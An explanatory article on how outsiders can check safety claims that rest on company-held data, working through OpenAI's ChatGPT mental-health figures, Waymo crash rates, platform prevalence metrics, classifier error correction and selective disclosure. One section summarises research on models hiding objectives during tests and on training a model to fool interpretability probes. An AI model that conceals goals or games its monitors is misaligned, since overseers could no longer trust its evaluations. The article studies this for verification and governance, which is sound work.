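# Independent verification of safety claims that rest on company-held deployment data

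## What these claims rest on and what counts as checking one

Companies often back statements about safety with records that only they can read. For example, a chatbot developer announces what share of its users show signs of a mental health crisis, a robotaxi operator publishes a crash rate, and a social network reports how often people see posts that break its rules. Independent verification means that someone the company does not control finds out whether such a statement is true. Medicine has decades of practice at this, because drug makers run trials of their own products. For online platforms and AI products, the methods for checking claims and the legal rights to do so are much newer.

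Deployment data are the records a company gathers while people use its product: conversations, usage logs, incident reports and the results of live experiments. In a live experiment, the company gives different users different versions of the product and compares what happens. A safety claim is a company's public statement that its product, or a protective measure in it, keeps harm below some level or reduces it. An effectiveness claim is a claim that a product works, and outsiders check it in much the same way.

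Developers also base claims on tests they run before release. For a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, such a test is usually a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. An outsider who has the prompts, the rule and the model can rerun it. This is often possible, but companies limit it. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Kevin Klyman and colleagues found that companies do not release reproducible versions of their internal safety tests, and that their terms of service prohibit much outside testing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send a model prompts and read its replies, and only if the developer agrees. Outsiders can still write new test prompts, whereas they cannot recreate the past user conversations that claims about deployment rest on.

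Test scores cannot replace data from real conversations. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it fills its pre-release tests with examples likely to make the model fail, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, lists how well safeguards perform in real use among the gaps in current evidence, and names access to data on real use as part of the solution.

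### Who holds the parts of a figure

Most safety figures are fractions. The numerator is the number of harmful events, and the denominator is the number of events that could have been harmful. To check a figure, an outsider needs both numbers and the labels used to identify which records count as harmful.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI holds the counts of flagged and active users, wrote the guide that defines a sign, and runs the system that looks for them. It candidly warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods mature, but outsiders have neither count and so cannot recalculate the percentage.

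Driverless cars are a better case because different parties hold different parts of the data. US regulators require operators to report crashes and then publish the reports, so the numerator of the crash rate is public. Operators don't have to report mileage, which is the denominator. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and its competitors do not, so outsiders can't work out the competitors' crash rates. Waymo takes most of its crash labels from the severity fields in its own crash reports, but uses police reports to decide which crashes caused serious injury. Its claim to be safer than human drivers also requires a crash rate for humans. Waymo's researchers calculated that rate from police records and public mileage data, then adjusted it for the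 areas where the cars drive and, in the comparison of all injury crashes, for crashes that people never report.

Social networks publish estimates of prevalence, which they define as the share of content views that went to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) said that it samples views, so a widely seen post is more likely to be included, and labels the sample itself. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use the same definition at Pinterest and have a language model do the labelling. The platform holds the views, the sample and the labels, and it writes the rules used for labelling.

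A change in labelling alone can shift such a figure substantially. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in its reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta also announced there that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that had improved enforcement. That may well be right, but a change in the measuring tool could produce the same fall, and readers cannot distinguish between the two explanations from the published percentages.

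### Four kinds of check

People use "verified" for several different exercises, which support different conclusions.

**Reproducing the sum** means applying the company's method to its records and labels to see whether the result matches the published number. Waymo (2025) provides download files for this purpose, which also let a researcher match each crash in its totals to a public federal report. Getting the same number rules out errors in the calculation, but it cannot show that the labels are sensible or the records complete, because the new calculation uses the same inputs.

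In a **reanalysis**, people who did not produce the original result analyze the same data using their own labels, exclusions and comparisons. The IIHS researchers did this with the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. By that count, Waymo's driverless cars still crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers, so the company's conclusion holds under labels it did not choose. However, the researchers still relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, and a reanalysis cannot recover records that were never in the data.

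**Replication** tests the same claim on newly collected data. Because it does not use the company's records, it can expose faults in them, but outsiders can rarely collect data on the same population. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) describes a study that comes close. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress and found that violent threats rose steeply after Meta relaxed its moderation. The study does not refute Meta's prevalence figures, because those figures cover views of everything on the service and could stay almost unchanged even if threats against 100 people multiplied.

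Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers must ask users for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs gathered from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Researchers can use such logs to study how a damaging conversation develops, but not to estimate how common such conversations are, because users who came to no harm did not send theirs.

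**Validating a tool at a new site** tests the tool itself, not a figure produced with it. The tool may be a classifier, which automatically labels each record as showing a problem or not. Outsiders run it on records from another hospital, country or group of users and compare its labels with their own. A tool that is useful in one place may not be useful in another, even if its error rates stay the same, because true cases may be rarer there. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If one conversation in 100 is a true case, half of its flags are correct. If one in 10,000 is, about one flag in 100 is correct. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases when it explains why its crisis figures are hard to estimate precisely. A tool that fails at the new site may still have worked where its makers built it, so the failure limits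 where others should use it but doesn't show whether the original figure was right.

### Why the data stay closed

Some of the reasons for keeping this data secret are good. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and removing names does not make a long conversation anonymous. Academics with no product to defend also restrict access for these reasons. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 reports, withholds the accounts people wrote for it and allows requests only for coded data with identifying details removed.

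Companies also have trade secrets to protect. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators more access but concedes that they could leak proprietary information, which it considers unlikely, and that supporting them takes staff time. Security is another concern, because an exact description of how a safeguard works helps people who want to get around it.

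The company also has a stake in the answer. Detailed logs may reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which could be used against it in court. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) calls the secrecy "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure." When a company refuses to share data on privacy grounds, an outsider usually cannot tell whether it is protecting users' privacy or withholding embarrassing data. One partial test is to ask for figures that identify nobody, such as the number of miles driven or messages sampled, although a competitor might value these.

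Companies can disclose information to selected outsiders without making it all public. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes how the company gave an outside advisory group confidential details of how it sampled and labelled content, so that the group could publish an assessment of the metrics. Strauss and colleagues propose a graded system for AI companies, in which verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. They also propose legal protection for companies that share data and for researchers who investigate. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a way to obtain data held by the largest platforms.

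### How much research looks at products in use

If outsiders cannot get deployment data, published research on deployed AI should be scarce. Strauss and colleagues tried to measure this by collecting 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find possible work on safety and reliability, then used a language model to check the results, which left 1,178 papers. The model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or post-deployment risks.

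Company research focused on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and testing, both of which mostly happen before release. The researchers used AI models to review the testing papers more closely and found that only about 15–35% dealt substantively with deployed systems. In a separate keyword search, high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones. Only four papers in the collection addressed the moderation and filtering systems that companies place around their models. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

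The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative-AI papers, not just those on safety. Papers were counted by topic, not by the data they used, so a laboratory benchmark of factual errors counts if its abstract mentions hallucinations, while a study of real medical conversations could be missed if its abstract lacked the right words. The sorting would be hard to repeat exactly because the paper names three different OpenAI models for it in different places. The researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe the safety testing of a new model. Their collection ends seven months before OpenAI published its crisis figures.

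The low academic share also has more than one possible explanation, since either lack of access or lack of interest would produce it. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern in company research to commercial incentives, which is plausible, but a count of papers cannot test that explanation and does not include unpublished internal studies. The study is good evidence that little public research on deployed AI existed by early 2025, but much weaker evidence about what companies know. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) later supported the narrower point about access, finding that private companies own the vast majority of naturally occurring data on how people use chatbots over long periods.

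### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for some safety claims no number of tests before release would be enough, so more testing cannot always make up for a lack of access to company data. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Developers answer with behavioural tests, which record how a model responds to prompts. But these tests cannot distinguish a model that conceals an objective during the test from one that never had one.

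They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance texts, comparing the access each text's evidence requires with the access outside evaluators get. None of the texts had a match for every claim. They object only to claims of absence, and consider behavioural tests adequate for measuring bias or showing that a model has some capability.

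The proposed remedy is evidence from inside the model, in three forms. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of, say, deception. The second is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that activity to see what it causes. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would rerun all three in a sealed computing environment and publish the results whatever they were.

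The proposed remedy is more open to objection than the diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that current methods for monitoring a model's internal computation lack robustness and reliability. Seth and Sankarapu expect the sealed procedure to work for now only on models much smaller than the largest. A developer could also train a model to show the pattern that a probe looks for, which would replace one fragile assurance with another. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection and reply that three separate lines of evidence are harder to fake than one.

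Other critics argue that proof of a model's inner state is unnecessary. Aviation manages risk through testing and structured safety arguments, and engineers can restrict what an AI system can do so that damage stays limited whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft fail in better understood ways, and that restrictions do not address the laws' requirements about the model itself. How far the laws contain such requirements is partly a matter of interpretation. California's SB 53, one of their main examples, requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu read into it a need to verify that hidden objectives are absent. They checked only four of the 21 texts against the primary wording, and they acknowledge that their coding is partly a judgement about what verifiers ought to be able to do.

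The central argument does not apply to most claims built on deployment data, because they concern outward events. Crashes, for example, can be counted without looking inside the software. Deployment records may even reveal bad behaviour that a test misses, if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Claims based on these records are fragile for the other reason in the definition, which is that no independent party can get at the evidence, even though it may be of the right kind.

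## Breaking a safety claim into parts that can be checked

Before asking a company for data, an outsider has to establish what the company claimed. Companies usually publish a safety figure as a percentage in one short sentence, and several different measurements may fit that sentence. The outsider can break the claim into the population (whose use the figure covers), the period, the unit (users, conversations or messages), the measuring tool, the comparison and the result, then ask the company for any part its text leaves out.

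OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations is a good example because it has more numbers than most similar announcements, and people have argued about them since. Its suicide figure means roughly that, in an unnamed week before October 27, 2025, OpenAI's detection system found explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users.

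OpenAI doesn't give the dates or explain whether "active users" includes people who chat without logging in. It describes but does not reproduce the guide that defines an indicator. It acknowledges that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms, but it gives no error rates. Readers can't tell whether 0.15% is the share of users the system flagged or whether staff had corrected that figure for errors. Readers also have no earlier figure to compare it with. Three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), listed similar gaps a week later. They added that OpenAI had not explained why it measured these conditions and left out others, such as substance abuse.

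### Prevalence and improvement are separate claims

OpenAI made two kinds of claim about each of three areas in the same announcement. The first is a prevalence estimate, which gives the share of users or messages that show signs of trouble. The second is an improvement claim, that the chatbot's answers now fall short less often than before.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
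|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in bad responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in bad responses on hard cases, rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| Automated score on hard cases, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

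A "bad response" here means one that does not fully comply with the behaviour set out in OpenAI's own guides. GPT-4o is an older model. GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model at the time; its previous version dates from August 15, 2025, and its new version from October 3, 2025.

The prevalence estimates describe people, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts them into headcounts based on 800 million weekly users: 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with a possibly unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI notes that these categories overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. The headcounts also don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. As Platformer points out, nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, so a service of this size would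 have many distressed users even if it affected none of them. Prevalence could also stay flat while the chatbot's answers got much better.

The improvement claim needs more care because its evidence has no common baseline. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, but the live-traffic figures and automated scores compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians' 39–52% therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 65–80% that OpenAI put at the top of its announcement.

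The live-traffic figures are the most relevant to users, but OpenAI published only the relative fall. A 65% drop could mean that the failure rate fell from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, a difference that matters to someone in a crisis. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI links the fall to the new model together with other safeguards it was introducing, so the figure does not isolate the new model's effect. All of the improvement figures measure the wording of answers, not whether users came to less harm.

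### What a score on hard cases means

The automated scores look the most dramatic, especially the jump from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and had language models grade the answers. Choosing difficult cases makes sense because dangerous conversations are so rare in ordinary traffic that a random sample would contain few, and a test on which every model scores 99% can't guide further work.

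However, choosing cases this way tends to exaggerate progress. Suppose two versions of a model each fail in a tenth of conversations, with no overlap between their failures. A test made only from the older version's failures would score the older version at 0% and the newer one at 100%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's tests are not that extreme, and the fall in live traffic suggests that much of the improvement is real. Still, failures fell more on the hard cases than in live traffic in two of the three categories. For psychosis and mania, they fell from 73% to 8% on the hard cases, a drop of 89%, compared with 65% in live traffic. For emotional reliance, the drops were 94% on the hard cases and about 80% in live traffic. The drops were close only for suicide and self-harm, at 61% and 65%.

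OpenAI uses the same guides to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance. A higher score therefore shows that the model follows the guides more closely, which helps users only to the extent that the guides are right.

Despite OpenAI's warning, readers easily mistake a score on hard cases for a failure rate in real use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that, by the company's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. That number appears to come from the 91% score in the table. The score covers deliberately difficult conversations and grades compliance with a set of desired behaviours, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations could be much lower. OpenAI published no absolute failure rate for live traffic that a journalist could have used instead.

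### How far clinicians agreed

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 chatbot responses for OpenAI and agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These ratings can help check the improvement claim, but not how accurately OpenAI's system identifies users in distress, because the clinicians judged the chatbot's answers.

OpenAI left out the share of responses that clinicians marked as bad, which readers need to judge whether 71–77% agreement is good. Two people who each mark half of the responses bad at random will agree 50% of the time. If each marks a fifth bad at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which would make 71% barely better than chance. Researchers usually report a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

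Random disagreement between raters tends to obscure a real gap between two models and rarely creates one, so it doesn't by itself undermine the finding that the new model did better. A bigger worry is that the clinicians may have known which model wrote each response, which could create a gap. OpenAI's report does not address this. The raters also came from a network that OpenAI assembled, and some members of that network wrote ideal responses for the company. Georgetown Law asks how independent these clinicians are, and whether OpenAI will publish any audits they carried out.

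### Users and messages

The share of users is larger than the share of messages in every column of the table, so a company that wants a small number can quote the share of messages. Both units are valid, since a per-user rate is suited to estimating how many people may need help, and a per-message rate to estimating how much of the chatbot's use involves such conversations.

Dividing the share of messages flagged by the share of users flagged also shows how concentrated the signs are. For psychosis and mania, 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users are flagged, a ratio of one seventh. So if the average user sends 35 messages a week (an invented number), the average flagged user sends about five that show signs. For emotional reliance, the ratio is one fifth, which gives about seven messages. This assumes that both rates cover the same week and that the flagged messages came from the flagged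 users.

The same calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures because they use different definitions. The user figure counts explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, which covers thoughts of suicide without a plan.

A per-user rate also depends on the length of the period. A weekly rate of 0.15% becomes about 0.6% over four weeks if different people show signs each week, but stays at 0.15% if they are the same people throughout. The first pattern would suggest many short crises and the second a smaller group in lasting trouble, but we can't tell which is happening from a single weekly figure.

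### The demand for proof, and what OpenAI published next

Two weeks before the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI and left in 2024, responded in a *New York Times* essay the same week the prevalence figures came out. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* quotes the essay's central demand: "People deserve more than just a company's word that it has addressed safety issues." Adler called the figures a great first step but objected that OpenAI had left out rates from earlier months. In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's syndicated version of the essay, he proposes regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already issue on other safety matters.

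Adler's objection is sound, because "mitigated" implies a change, and a single prevalence figure can't show one. OpenAI did give a before-and-after comparison of the chatbot's responses, but it didn't report absolute rates or say who graded the live conversations.

A series of prevalence figures would not be enough on its own, however. The share of distressed users could fall because the chatbot stopped making people worse, or because distressed people left a chatbot that kept referring them to a helpline. It could also fall because many healthier users joined, or because OpenAI changed its definitions. To account for each change in definitions, the company could run the old and new measuring tools on the same sample and publish both results.

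OpenAI's later posts did not supply the missing comparison. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put weekly users at more than 900 million and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, reported more improvements. In long conversations where risk emerged gradually, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%. These results came from internal tests on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. The post gives neither starting nor final scores, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Neither post contains a new prevalence estimate or responds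 to Adler.

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours without a break. That percentage needs a time period, because the share who do this on a given day will be smaller than the share who have ever done it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, adds that nearly half of teenage users paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. OpenAI presented this as evidence that its measures work. But some of these teenagers would have stopped in those five minutes without the reminder, and readers can't tell how many from the published figure. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random group of users in equally long chats and comparing how many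 stop with and without it.

### Correcting a rate for the classifier's mistakes

The largest gap in the October 2025 prevalence estimates is the accuracy of the tool behind them. Suppose 0.15% is the raw share of users that a classifier flagged. Some of those flags will be false alarms, and the classifier will have missed some real cases. How often it makes these mistakes depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of everyone else it leaves unflagged. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity.

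The flagged users consist of the true cases that the classifier caught and the other users it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

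The table below applies it to an observed rate of 0.15%, assuming a sensitivity of 80% and four values for specificity. OpenAI's report gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity.

| Specificity | Share of flags that are correct | True rate | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 93% | 0.175% | 1.4 million |
| 99.95% | 67% | 0.125% | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 33% | 0.063% | 500,000 |
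| 99.85% | 0% | 0% | none |

The same published figure could correspond to 1.4 million people or to nobody, depending on which of the four classifiers produced it, though all four would look excellent in a product description. At 99.85% specificity, false alarms alone would produce the whole 0.15%. At any lower specificity, the formula would give a negative number, which would mean that the assumed error rate can't be right for this traffic.

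Sensitivity matters less than specificity here. At a specificity of 99.95%, halving the sensitivity to 40% would double the estimate to 0.25%, but no sensitivity could reduce it to zero. False positives could distort the psychosis figure even more than the suicide figure because the psychosis figure is lower. With a specificity of 99.95% and a sensitivity of 80%, an observed 0.07% would correspond to a true rate of 0.025%, and with a specificity of 99.93%, every flag could be false.

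The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the claim. Suppose a classifier reads single messages and wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, a specificity of 99.999%. If its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 0.05% of users who send 50 harmless messages a week, which is a third of the published suicide figure. Heavy users are more likely to be wrongly flagged than light ones, so a rise in average use could increase the apparent prevalence of distress even if no one's health changed.

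The calculation shows that, without the classifier's error rates, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's figures are too high, too low or accurate. The company may have had people review the flags or corrected the rate before publishing it, and a classifier that misses many cases would make the figures too low.

### How many records a company has to check

A company might reply that it tested its classifier and found no false alarms. How much that is worth depends on the number of true negatives in the test, meaning records that really show no sign of the problem. If the false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent true negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 0.05% or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be no higher than 5% when f is 0.0005:

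0.9995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9995) ≈ 5,990

Ruling out a false-alarm rate of 0.05% or higher takes about 6,000 true negatives with no false alarms, or about 9,500 with one. When there are no false alarms, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate to be ruled out. Finding no false alarms in 1,000 true negatives therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%. That is twice the published share of users, so every flag could still be wrong.

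The records must also resemble ordinary traffic. A test set of recipes and homework questions would make the classifier look better than it is in daily use, while one full of questions about overdoses from crime novelists and nursing students would make it look worse.

Once the classifier is running, reviewers can measure false alarms with less work by taking a random sample of the users it flagged and counting how many they confirm. The confirmed share is called precision, and the true rate equals the observed rate × precision / sensitivity. With a sample of 400 flagged users, reviewers could estimate precision to within about five percentage points. If they confirmed two thirds, the classifier would have correctly flagged 0.10% of users, out of the 0.15% it flagged in total.

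Missed cases are much harder to count. If the true rate is 0.125% and the classifier catches 80% of cases, it misses one user in 4,000. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of 40,000 randomly chosen users to find about ten missed cases. It would be more practical to sample heavily from users whom the classifier almost flagged, where misses are likely to be common, and lightly from the rest, then weight the results to match the full population. Measuring sensitivity this way would still require employees or contractors to read the private conversations of people who had given no cause for concern.

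Reviewers also make mistakes, and they see only text. A "true case" in these calculations is a user whose conversations a careful reader would label as showing signs of a crisis, and that label is not a diagnosis.

### The numbers that would make the claim checkable

Georgetown Law's authors drew up a long list of disclosures to ask for, covering complaints, executive pay, recalls and much else. Many of these would be useful for judging how a company is run, but the list does not ask for a classifier's error rates, and a company could answer most of it without making a prevalence figure any easier to check. For claims like those of October 2025, a much shorter list would do:

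1. The dates covered, and the numbers of users and messages that the company examined and flagged.
2. The number of randomly chosen flagged users that reviewers checked, and the number they confirmed.
3. The number of unflagged users that reviewers checked, how the company chose them, and the number of missed cases found.
4. The same counts for at least one earlier period, using the same classifier and definitions.
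5. The number of live responses graded before and after the change, and the number that fell short each time.
6. For responses that two people graded, how often both called the response good, both called it bad, or they disagreed.

The labelling guide should accompany these counts, because without it nobody can know what the reviewers confirmed. A company can use invented conversations as examples in the guide.

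An outsider could use the first three items to recalculate the prevalence estimate and put a margin of error on it. The fourth would address Adler's objection, and the last two would replace "65% fewer" with a pair of rates of known reliability. None of the items requires releasing a conversation. The burden seems modest for the flagged users and the responses, since OpenAI has already paid for clinicians to rate more than 1,800 answers. It is heavier for the unflagged users, for the reasons above. A company that finds the work too expensive could at least publish the first two items and state that its sensitivity is unknown.

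A company could still publish false counts or sample carelessly. But specific numbers are easier to test later against internal records than a rounded percentage, and publishing them commits the company to a method.

Claims about a protective measure need slightly different counts. When OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, it promised alerts to parents whose accounts were linked to their children's. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* lists the missing information: how many families had linked their accounts, how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how long alerts take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send one. Counting missed alerts is another way to measure sensitivity, but it needs a time limit because an alert that arrives the next day may be too late. When the nonprofit's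 tests in October found late and missing alerts, OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably ended before the parental controls became active, which can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, as 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI could narrow that dispute by publishing the distribution of delays between linking and activation, and between a worrying message and the alert.

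## What companies leave out and how funding shapes results

A figure can be accurate and still mislead if the company picked it from many others. This is selective disclosure, the practice of publishing results, measures or periods that favour the company and withholding others. Suppose a chatbot developer measures its product's effect on loneliness, sleep and depression, but publishes only the result for loneliness. An outsider who checks that result will learn nothing about the other two. Selective disclosure can happen without any plan to deceive, because staff have little reason to write up a study with disappointing results.

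### Forms of selective disclosure

The simplest omission is an unpublished study, which outsiders usually never learn about. A company or its defenders can also choose the measure that suits them. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, in the World Happiness Report (2026), discuss a 2022 review of 226 studies. Its headline finding was that social media use has almost no correlation (0.01) with a combined measure of well-being, but it also found correlations of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended his company before the US Senate with a National Academies report that cited the review prominently. Haidt and Rausch, who argue that social media harm teenagers, also choose what to emphasise, focusing on girls and heavy users, for whom the associations are larger.

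The starting date of a comparison matters just as much. In Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a reply to lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, the company points out that the share of American 12-to-17-year-olds with major depressive episodes fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, according to a government survey. But the same survey found about 16% in 2019, so a comparison that began before the pandemic would show almost no fall. (The survey's method changed in between, which makes that comparison rough.)

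Companies can also report on the users who make a product look good. A safety tool may work well for everyone who switches it on and still protect very few people. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states suing Meta showed a federal jury internal documents about Instagram's safety tools. The states said the documents proved Meta knew that only a small share of teenagers had adopted the tools (MLex, 2026).

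Finally, a company can publish late or in part. It may release a result only after the decision it would have influenced. It may also black out passages, as Anthropic did in an assessment by the outside evaluator METR, or remove fields from the data tools it offers researchers.

### Many measures and one published result

Statistical tests allow for luck, but only for one try at a time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Suppose that a new protective measure has no effect on anything, and the company tests it on n independent outcomes. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one "significant" result is:

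1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a company tests 10 independent outcomes at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result. With 20 independent tests, the chance is 64%. A company can quickly reach 20 comparisons by looking at five outcomes in two age groups over two periods.

These percentages are too high for most real cases, for two reasons. Half of the results that arise by chance would make the product look harmful, so the probability of at least one that favors the company is 22% with 10 outcomes and 40% with 20. Outcomes also tend to move together. Someone who spends less time on an app will probably open it less often too, so testing both is less likely to produce a lucky result than testing two unrelated outcomes.

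The usual correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 10 outcomes, a result would have to pass at 0.5%, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. Readers can't make this correction if they don't know that there were 10 outcomes.

Choosing a period works the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers in 5% of risky conversations on average, and the monthly rate varies randomly with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The rate in the best of 12 months will be about 4.2%, even though the chatbot has not improved.

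For the largest companies, selective reporting is often a bigger problem than chance findings. An experiment on ten million users can detect tiny effects, so nearly every difference it finds will be real. But a change to an app may reduce bullying and also keep teenagers up later at night. If the company publishes only the first effect, the published result is true, but readers also need the second, which no statistical correction can supply.

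### When silence is informative

When a company publishes nothing on some question, outsiders should sometimes assume the worst. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider a seller who can stay silent but can't lie, facing buyers who know that the seller has the information. Both papers show that these buyers will assume the worst if the seller stays silent, so a seller with anything better to report will disclose it.

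Suppose a safety result can be anything from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), with every value equally likely. If companies with results below 50 kept quiet, outsiders would expect a silent company to have scored 25 on average. A company with 45 would then look better if it published. Once every company above 25 publishes, outsiders would expect a silent company to have scored 12.5 on average, so a company with 20 publishes too. This continues until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

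Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) changes one assumption by making outsiders unsure whether the company has a result. A company with a bad result can then withhold it and pass for one that never measured anything.

Let p be the probability that the company measured, and t the score below which it stays silent. A company that never measured has an expected score of 50. A company that measured and is hiding the result has an expected score of t/2. Outsiders who hear nothing average the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. A company whose score is exactly t is indifferent between publishing and silence, so t must equal that average:

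t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

The solution is:

t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the company measured | It hides results below | Chance that a silent company is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company has measured, the company can safely hide results below about 41, and most silent companies have no result to report. If outsiders put the chance at 90%, the company can safely hide only results below about 24, and most silent companies are concealing a result. So the first thing to establish is what the company measured. Proving that a result exists makes it harder to withhold, even if outsiders haven't seen it.

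A company's silence is stronger evidence of a bad result when outsiders know it has the data. Robotaxi operators certainly know how far their cars have driven, so ignorance can't explain why Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage. For OpenAI's crisis figures, measuring the classifier's sensitivity would be expensive, and outsiders don't know whether the company did it. Its silence on that point is therefore much weaker evidence of a bad result.

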